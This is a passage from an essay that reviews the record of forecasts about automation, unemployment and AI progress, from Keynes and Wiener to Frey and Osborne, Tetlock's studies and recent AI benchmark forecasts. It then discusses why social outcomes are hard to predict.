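Keynes also made his forecast conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. Neither condition held, but incomes still grew roughly as he expected, so the conditions are a poor excuse for his mistake about working hours.

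American economists argued about whether machines were causing the unemployment of the 1930s. Ewan Clague, who later ran the government's labour statistics, wrote in 1935 that machines were displacing workers faster than employers could reabsorb them, and he expected this to continue. He added that the surplus of older workers would eventually be "eliminated by age and death". Edna Lonigan, at the Department of Labor, replied in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed prices that failed to adjust. The argument spread well beyond economists. The historian Amy Sue Bix, in *Inventing Ourselves Out of Jobs?* (2000), describes how cinema musicians campaigned against recorded sound after talking films put them out of work.

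Events supported Lonigan over Clague, at least on the cause of unemployment. American unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and still about 15% in 1940, but it fell to just over 1% in 1944, when the government was buying factory goods on a huge scale. Part of that fall came from military service, which took millions of men out of the labour market. But unemployment stayed near 4% for several years after they came home, even though the machines were still there.

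### Automation in the 1950s and 1960s

In August 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the American car workers' union, to warn him about automatic factories. Wiener guessed, in a passage Portside quotes, that a critical situation would arise in "some ten to twenty years". If a war forced industry to replace conscripted workers quickly, he thought, large-scale industrial unemployment might follow within two years.

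Wiener reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), he predicted unemployment that would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke".

War broke out in Korea within a year of the letter, though it needed far fewer soldiers than the Second World War. American unemployment was about 3% when the war ended and 3.5% in 1969, at the end of Wiener's twenty-year period. But he was right that many factory workers would suffer. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* quotes an estimate that more than a million of them lost their jobs to the first wave of automation, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union.

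Unemployment rose slowly after 1953, and some people blamed computers. In March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), whose members included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Heilbroner, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", their word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. They predicted that if cybernation spread through services as many experts expected, private firms would create no significant number of new jobs in the coming years. They wanted the government to guarantee every family an adequate income, not to slow the machines down.

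They supported this with figures. Output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year since 1960, well above the historical average. The economy had added 4.3 million jobs between 1957 and 1962, but by their count private industry had created only about 200,000 of them through its own efforts. A durable machine could cost as little as a third of the yearly wage of the worker it replaced.

The sociologist Daniel Bell, writing in The New York Review of Books in November 1965, accused the committee of confusing changes in particular industries with changes in the whole economy. He put productivity growth at about 2.5% a year, in line with the long-run average. The committee had relied on three years of recovery from a recession, when productivity often grows unusually fast. Bell also cited a government survey of ten federal agencies where new data-processing machines had affected 1,325,000 employees.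 Over three years the machines displaced 1,600 of them, and only 2% of those lost their jobs.

Congress had meanwhile set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, which published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. Bell and Reuther were members. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and that unemployment had risen because demand had grown too slowly.

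Its reasoning is that if output per hour grows by 3% a year and the labour force by 1.5%, while each worker's hours fall by 0.5%, output has to grow by about 4% a year to keep unemployment steady. If it grows more slowly, unemployment rises, even without any unusual change in technology. Machines largely determine which workers lose their jobs, but how many people are out of work, and for how long, depends mostly on total demand.

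The commission's view held up much better than the committee's. Congress cut taxes in early 1964, and unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% by the time the commission reported. The commission projected 88.7 million jobs in 1975, about 18 million more than in 1964, and the actual number was about 86 million. The projection assumed 3% unemployment, but a severe recession pushed the 1975 rate above 8%. The commission had said that public policy would be to blame for any such rise, which made its position hard to refute. Still, the oil crisis explains that recession much better than computers do.

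The two groups agreed more on policy than on forecasts. The commission also recommended a minimum income, along with public jobs for people who couldn't find private ones. Reuther and four other members signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

### Herbert Simon's two forecasts

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016) dates the prediction to 1960, while The American Interest dates it to 1956. Simon reprinted it in his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. Even counting from 1965, the twenty years ended in 1985, when machines were still far from that capability.

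People who quote the line usually leave out the rest of the passage. Simon thought that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything, because of comparative advantage, the principle that it is most efficient to give each worker or machine the tasks where its lead is greatest or its disadvantage smallest. In an example that Bell quotes, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Firms would then employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Dictation machines and word processors later replaced most stenographers, but Simon was right that total employment would keep growing.

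Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that Simon's book contains an early proof that automation raises average wages if machines become cheaper relative to consumer goods. Simon was far too optimistic about computers but mostly right about jobs. In 1966 he wrote in The New York Review of Books that automation was a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and the bomb.

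### Hopeful forecasts that failed

Optimists of the period made equally bad predictions. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". Historians still disagree about whether he meant power from fission or fusion. Nuclear fuel is cheap, but most of the cost of nuclear electricity comes from building the power station, and households still pay for every unit.

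Simon also predicted that the average American family would have an income of $28,000 by 2006 in 1966 prices, or about $174,000 in 2006 prices. The actual average was less than $80,000. Heilbroner attacked the forecast for the wrong reason. According to *Automation Anxiety* (Akst, 2013), he doubted that people could find enough to buy with so much money and imagined the economy turning into "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that people could think of reasonable ways to spend it "without vomiting".

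Like Keynes, many writers of the time expected an age of leisure. The futurist Herman Kahn predicted in 1967 that Americans would have a four-day week and thirteen weeks of holiday. As late as 1974 the US Interior Department thought leisure might become "the most perplexing problem of the future".

### Rifkin and the end of work

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin revived the pessimistic case in *The End of Work* (1995). He argued that computers were replacing people in farming, factories and services at the same time, so no growing sector was left to absorb the displaced workers. He expected the new knowledge industries to hire only a small elite. Rifkin also quoted with approval a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force might be enough to produce all the goods people wanted.

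When the thirty years ended in 2025, farming alone still employed about a quarter of the world's workers, and the number of Americans on non-farm payrolls had risen from about 117 million to about 159 million. Rifkin's timing was also unlucky, because American unemployment fell to 4% within five years of the book.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

The most widely quoted recent figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation, perhaps within "a decade or two".

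Frey and Osborne first asked a group of machine-learning researchers to judge, from descriptions of 70 occupations, whether computer-controlled equipment could do all of the tasks in each one, given enough data. They then recorded how much every occupation needed nine abilities that were difficult for machines, such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. They used a statistical model to relate these abilities to the researchers' 70 judgements, and to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations with a probability above 70% counted as high risk, and they employed 47% of workers.

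Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, but they did not predict that those jobs would disappear. They wrote that they made no attempt to estimate how many jobs firms would actually automate, which also depends on wages, regulation and the cost of the machines. Many people who repeated the number left out this qualification.

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn lowered the estimated share of jobs at high risk of automation to 9% in a 2016 paper for the OECD. They used a survey of what individual workers did, because people with the same job title do different things. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, but only 24% of them could do their work with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact.

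The 9% estimate partly depends on Frey and Osborne's work. Arntz and her co-authors estimated how individual workers' tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores, so they relied on the original judgements about the 70 occupations. Estimating risk for individual workers also moved many of them from the top of the scale to the middle, just below the 70% cut-off. The large gap between the two figures therefore depends partly on where the cut-off is set. Neither paper measured jobs that firms had automated.

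Michael Handel compared warnings about automation with actual job growth in a 2022 article for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He found little sign that job losses had sped up or departed from earlier trends in the occupations most often described as threatened. His article predates the spread of chatbots. Later evidence from the US and France shows that job prospects have worsened for young people in some occupations exposed to AI, but it doesn't establish the cause.

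Frey and Osborne considered some of these occupations safe. They gave software developers and writers each about a 4% chance of being automatable, because they expected originality to be difficult for machines. Their list of what is difficult for machines has held up no better than the 47% estimate.

### Hinton on radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. He reasoned that neural networks were improving quickly at recognising images and could learn from far more scans than a doctor sees in a lifetime.

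The longer deadline passed in 2026, and hospitals still employed radiologists, many of whom use AI to help them read scans. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places, and that average pay was about 48% higher than in 2015. She also cited a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Their other work includes choosing which scans to do, supervising them, and talking to patients and other doctors.

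Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may turn out to be right, but a student who followed his advice in 2016 would have missed a decade of well-paid work.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

Part of Hinton's mistake was to treat a task as a whole job. This matters even when the machine works well, because doing one task more cheaply can increase demand for the rest of the job. Frey and Osborne's readers made the same mistake with occupations.

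Many forecasters also assumed that firms would use a machine soon after its invention. The commission examined the delay in a study of twenty major innovations, which typically took 37 years to get from technical discovery to commercial product before the First World War and 14 years after the Second. Another study, of twelve innovations, found that it took between one and fifteen more years for half the firms in an industry to adopt them. The commission concluded that any technology likely to matter much within ten years was already recognisable, which is a good reason to trust ten-year forecasts more than fifty-year ones.

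The Triple Revolution committee and Rifkin left new kinds of work out of their forecasts. A forecaster can list existing jobs and cross off those a machine could do, but she can't list jobs that nobody has invented, so this method always makes future work look scarce. Mokyr and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century economists also failed to foresee telegraph operators and trained engineers. David Autor's lists of new job titles show that this is a large omission.

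Clague and the committee also blamed technology for the effects of a weak economy. Fears about machines tend to be strongest when growth is slow, and many people blamed technology again after the 2008 financial crisis, when weak demand was the more plausible explanation.

Forecasters sometimes get the direction right and the date wrong. This is the hardest error to judge, because a forecaster can keep saying "not yet" indefinitely. *How We're Predicting AI* found that people have tended to predict that human-level AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, whenever they were asked. But a prediction can still come true later than expected. In 1956 Bell expected many older workers to struggle to find suitable jobs again and some places to become "depressed areas". Akst cites estimates that the median earnings of American men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28% between 1969 and 2009, and by 66% for men without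 a high school diploma. Trade and early retirement account for some of the fall, but Bell had predicted fairly well who would lose out.

### Do past false alarms count against new ones?

People often argue that present warnings of mass unemployment are wrong because earlier ones were. In *Were the Luddites right*, for example, the journalist Ronald Bailey observes that the mass unemployment Wiener warned of never came. Mokyr and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument and think permanent mass unemployment "highly unlikely".

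The argument works well against anyone who repeats the old mistakes. The record gives us good reason to ignore a forecaster who counts the tasks that AI can do and predicts the same number of lost jobs. The argument works less well against warnings in general. People whose smoke alarm goes off every time someone makes toast learn to disregard it, but they still don't know whether the house is on fire. Similarly, a long run of false alarms about machines mainly shows that the alarms carry little information, so we have to look at the machines themselves. If past failures were enough to refute new predictions, the failed predictions of more leisure and cheap electricity would refute the optimists too.

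The famous failures are also an unrepresentative sample, because people repeat spectacularly wrong predictions for decades. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the AI forecasts in one well-known collection came from three groups of people, partly because the collectors moved in the same circles. He also doubts the authenticity of one of the most quoted predictions, attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in *Life* magazine in 1970, that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied having said it. The typical expert was much more cautious than the quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty.

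A warning can also change what happens. When Bo Gong and colleagues surveyed Canadian medical students for a 2019 paper, about a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said anxiety about AI had put them off. Such warnings may have made the shortage of radiologists slightly worse. Warnings might also prevent the unemployment they predict by frightening governments into action, but this is hard to demonstrate. Congress passed the 1964 tax cut a month before the Triple Revolution memorandum reached Johnson, so the memorandum can't have prompted it. General worry about unemployment did help to create the automation commission, whose findings were mostly reassuring.

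The most serious weakness of the argument is that AI may not be comparable to the earlier machines. Predictions depend heavily on the choice of reference class, the set of past cases with which someone compares a new one. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or make decisions, so displaced workers had plenty left to do. They admit it is "frighteningly plausible" that machines with these abilities will be different. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* compares people with horses. The number of horses and mules in America fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because engines could do almost everything the animals did.

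Mokyr and colleagues reply that comparative advantage will leave most people with useful work, which was also Simon's argument. The principle guarantees that there is always something a person does at the smallest disadvantage, but not that the work pays enough to live on. Horses also had a comparative advantage in something, but their work eventually became worth less than the cost of feeding them.

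Unlike horses, people own property, vote, buy things and can invent new work for one another. But if a machine could do nearly every task at low cost, Wiener's point about competing with slave labour would apply, because no employer would pay a person much more than the machine cost. His forecast failed partly because the machines of 1949 could do very few tasks.

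## Forecasts of technology that were scored

Scoring every prediction in a set tests forecasters more fairly than citing their famous failures. Researchers have done this for politics, technology in general and the cost of particular products, and in the last few years mostly for AI.

### How to score a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and eight of them happen. Her forecasts for those eight score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 each, and the other two score (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 each, so her average is 0.16. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

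Overstating or understating her confidence would not have helped her. Her average would have been 0.20 if she had called all ten events certain, and also if she had said 60% every time.

A score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports a score of 0.146 for the pooled forecasts of superforecasters, the people with the best measured records on short-range questions, and 0.195 for those of ordinary forecasters. The forecasting site Metaculus also reported an average of 0.146 for a 2018–2019 contest on AI, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). The two figures match by coincidence, since the questions were different and many of those on AI had no answer yet.

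### Tetlock's experts and the superforecasters

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over almost twenty years, he asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events.

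Philip Tetlock published his results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Overall, the experts did slightly worse than if they had given every possible outcome the same chance. They were about as accurate as well-read people forecasting outside their own field, and less accurate than simple rules that extrapolated the recent past. About 15% of the outcomes they called impossible or nearly impossible happened. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worst, especially when they made long-range forecasts about their own speciality.

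Later research was more encouraging. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, ran a tournament in forecasting world events. Tetlock's team won easily by training volunteers, putting them in groups and giving more weight to forecasts from those with good records. The top 2% became known as superforecasters, and most stayed near the top in later years.

Tetlock's two projects don't contradict each other, because most of the tournament's questions had answers within a year, while many of the earlier ones were about events several years ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner wrote that the accuracy of the original experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out.

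Crowds are also well calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts were generally well calibrated but systematically biased in some of the areas that matter most.

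These results apply only to questions precise enough to score, such as whether unemployment will exceed 6% next June. Techno-optimists and Luddites argue about questions more like whether a machine will make working life worse, which is too vague to score in a tournament.

### Old forecasts of new technology

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. Fewer than half had arrived on time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, probably because computing got steadily cheaper throughout the period and the trend was easy to see.

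Two later studies found a similar advantage for computing. Shannon Fye and colleagues, in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), compared several methods and found that short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Numerical methods predicted dates better than experts did, but experts were better at predicting whether something would happen at all. Overall, the forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

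In *Long-term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti graded predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They judged the overall accuracy to be quite high, and much higher for gathering and processing information than for weapons and other technologies with physical effects.

Scored forecasts are the best evidence against the strongest kind of forecast scepticism, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities, so a safe prediction counts as much as a daring one. Many were also so vague that a judge had to decide what the forecaster had meant. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this literature in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and concluded, mainly for these reasons, that we don't know how well people can forecast ten or more years ahead.

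The State of AI Report, a yearly review that ends with predictions for the next twelve months, has the same problem. Its publishers have graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 and count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. They deserve credit for checking, but they both chose the questions and graded the answers.

### Cost curves

Price forecasts provide a cleaner test, because prices don't need interpretation. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy and colleagues collected the costs and output of 62 technologies. For each past year, they used only the data available by then to forecast later costs, and compared several formulas. Two simple ones did best. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year, while in Wright's law it falls by a constant percentage every time the total amount ever produced doubles.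 Wright's law did slightly better, but the two are hard to tell apart when production grows steadily.

J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond then worked out how far to trust such a forecast, in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock. If the shocks have standard deviation σ, and *m* years of data go into estimating the trend, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is roughly

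σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The formula for expected forecast error has two terms. The first comes from future shocks. The second comes from a slight error in the estimated trend, and it grows faster because that error repeats every year. Farmer and Lafond tested a version of the formula on 53 technologies, and the spread of the actual errors was close to what it implied.

For example, suppose a product's cost has been falling by about 10% a year, with σ = 0.1 and twenty years of data. The typical error is a factor of about 1.3 for a forecast five years ahead and about 1.9 for one twenty years ahead. The best guess is that in twenty years the product will cost 14% of today's price, with a typical range from 7% to 25%, so we can be fairly sure that it will be much cheaper.

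Forecasts that ignored such trends did badly. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall in the 2010s. The projections came from large models of the energy system and the economy. Their average was a fall of 2.6% a year, and none was above 6%. The cost actually fell by about 15% a year.

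Extrapolation looks somewhat better in these studies than it would in practice. The data include only technologies with decades of cost records, which excludes most failures, and Farmer and Lafond also dropped technologies whose costs were not clearly falling. Cost curves also forecast only cost. A good one in 1800 might have predicted how cheap cotton cloth would become, but not what handloom weavers would earn.

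### When AI researchers guessed the dates

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. Although Grace's team knew of Tetlock's discouraging results, they argued in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) that AI might still be predictable, because long-run progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy had been regular even though individual breakthroughs were not.

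In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander graded AI researchers' forecasts. Of the milestones whose dates he could judge, six came earlier than the median expert had predicted and six came later. The researchers had correctly predicted that AI would write a passable high-school history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the forecasts were far less accurate. Nine milestones came earlier than predicted and none came later. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of it happening so soon. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. An AI had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, for example, but the experts predicted this for 2027. ChatGPT reached five others within about three months, though the experts had expected them to take between four and ten years.

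Alexander suspects that many of the respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the date was. Six years passed between the two surveys, and the typical predicted date moved back by three. If he is right, the good results of 2016 owed a lot to luck. The researchers also gave inconsistent answers about full automation. Their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when Grace asked about every occupation.

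Professional forecasters also underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, a standard test for AI models that uses problems from school mathematics competitions. The forecasters expected the top score a year later to be about 13%, but it was 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), in Steinhardt's contests the superforecasters on one platform underestimated progress the most, and the Metaculus crowd did much better. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states instead that experts missed by more than the forecasters. The first account is more likely to be correct, because it names the groups and because a larger tournament found the same pattern.

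### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, ran that tournament from June to October 2022. According to Bridget Williams, who wrote up part of it with the institute, the 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI, biological risk and other fields. They answered questions about threats to humanity, some with answers due in two years and others in 2100.

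By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group had given to the AI results that occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
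| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by much more, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters in climate technology, but they were wrong. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had forecast 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million.

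Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen, such as attacks with biological weapons, and assuming no change works well for those. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, though not enough to beat the rule that extended the trend.

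The organisers also hoped to learn whom to believe about the distant future. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their median estimates were 20% and 9%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed anybody's mind.

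Accuracy on the 38 questions was not significantly correlated with any view of the long-range risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. The people who predicted 2024 best were about as worried about 2100 as everyone else, so their record can't show which view of those risks is right. Another set of questions comes due in 2030 and might help, but even eight years is a short horizon for testing a claim about the end of the century.

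There are other reasons to give the long-range figures little weight. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had been to a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about human extinction. When the institute put the extinction questions to members of the public, estimates given in odds, such as one in a thousand, were also about a million times lower than estimates given in percentages. The choice of format would probably affect superforecasters less, because they are more used to probabilities, but nobody knows how much less.

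### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The research group Epoch AI has checked 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, had answered a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts. SWE-bench Verified tests the repair of real software, Cybench tests hacking, and FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems.

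| What they forecast | Around the start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

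The respondents' benchmark forecasts were close, except on Cybench, though they expected too much on SWE-bench. They did worse on revenue, which was almost twice what they expected, and on public concern, which was less than a third of what they expected. Part of the revenue error came from an out-of-date starting figure, because the true rate at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Even from a start of $6.4 billion, the growth rates many respondents expected would have produced a forecast of less than $20 billion.

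Many of them also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 70% to 87% of the time for the benchmarks, which is decent, but only 58% of the time for revenue. Other people have been far more overconfident. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) asked his readers for 90% ranges on thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. On the question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be.

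The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, covers the following months and gets a more one-sided result. He compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd had expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, a bolder forecast than most, but the score reached 94% in September.

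The biggest miss was in mathematical research. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for machines solving an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize for each. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its AI had solved one. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

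The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel made the same kind of mistake. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

Todd selected the forecasts he discusses, and he had argued in early 2025 that AI was moving faster than people thought, so he had some stake in the conclusion. But he also counts his own misses. His explanation is that benchmark scores usually rise along a curve, so going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, while forecasters tend to add two points instead of doubling the score.

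### Adoption, jobs and knowing what has already happened

Forecasts of AI use and revenue were also too low. Most of the forecasters in Todd's comparison expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but they used it for 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. On most other measures, progress has been 70–90% as fast as in that scenario.

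Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though young Americans in exposed jobs may be an exception. This forecast was easy to get right because technology rarely changes the whole economy visibly in any two-year period, so it shows little about anyone's ability to foresee a change when one comes.

A more basic difficulty with social effects is that people can be wrong about effects they have already lived through. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker and colleagues describe a randomised trial that METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.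 Beforehand, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer with AI. Economists and machine-learning researchers whom METR consulted had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

The result applied to sixteen programmers working on code they already understood, with tools that are now long out of date. METR began repeating the experiment in August 2025 and reported early in 2026 that programmers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less. Neither figure was clearly different from zero. METR thought the true savings were probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld from the study the tasks where they expected it to help most.

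So the programmers' forecast may have been roughly right for the tools of a year later, but their misjudgement of their own work is harder to dismiss. If skilled people can't tell whether a tool has made them faster this month, surveys of how people think AI has affected their productivity are weak evidence, and forecasts based on those surveys are even weaker.

### Scepticism, or a correction towards faster progress?

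Todd's evidence suggests that forecasters who keep underestimating AI should raise their forecasts until they no longer do so. This works for an individual, and Todd thinks his own predictions improved after he raised his. A superforecaster who in 2022 gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal should expect more from AI now.

Correcting forecasts for past underestimates is harder in general. The 2016 researchers' forecasts were too early as often as they were too late. Epoch AI found that after OpenAI announced a strong new model in December 2024, the median forecast for FrontierMath went from about 30% too low to about 10% too high, so people can overcorrect within weeks. There were also fewer independent misses than there appear to be, because MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad all improved as the same kind of model got better. Someone who underestimated that model would have missed all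 three.

Whether people expect too much or too little depends on what they are forecasting. They underestimated AI's test results and revenue, and expected too much from hydrogen and carbon capture. They also overestimated public concern about technology and how much AI would help sixteen programmers. The benchmark results are a good reason to expect faster progress in AI, but they don't justify concluding that mass unemployment or a cure for most diseases must be closer, because nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of that kind.

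The scores give sceptics of forecasting some support, because people's ranges are usually too narrow and they become less accurate the further ahead they forecast. But the scores fit poorly with radical agnosticism, Tyler Cowen's view that every specific scenario for AI is unlikely. The superforecasters treated a gold medal in 2025 as one unlikely scenario among many, and it happened. Giving every bold prediction a low probability amounts to forecasting that things will go on roughly as before, and since 2021 that has been one of the worst forecasts of what AI can do. A sceptic who doubts everyone's foresight should have very wide ranges that easily include fast progress.

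Better forecasters may not help much with the dispute over how fast technology should develop. According to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI systems now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, but have yet to prove they can make conditional forecasts, which ask how one event would change the chance of another. Whether to hurry a technology or hold it back is a question of this kind, and forecasts about it are very hard to score because nobody observes what would have happened under the other choice.

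## Why social outcomes are hard to predict

People may forecast social outcomes badly because they lack good data and methods, which they can hope to improve, or because some outcomes are impossible to know in advance. Philosophers and economists have argued for the second explanation in several ways, and since 2006 sociologists have tested it with experiments and prediction contests.

### Popper and MacIntyre on new knowledge

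The philosopher Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), attacked the belief that history follows laws from which we can work out its next stages. He called this belief historicism and counted Marxism as an example. In the preface he offered a refutation, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* outlines in three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
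2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Popper thought logic alone showed that future discoveries cannot be predicted. If a scientist or a computer could work out today what it will discover next year, it would have made the discovery today.

Herbert Marcuse, reviewing the book in *Historical Laws*, thought Popper had described historicism selectively so that he could link it to totalitarianism. The reply in Mises Wire disputes the second step of Popper's argument. Future science will very probably surprise us, but logic doesn't prove that it must.

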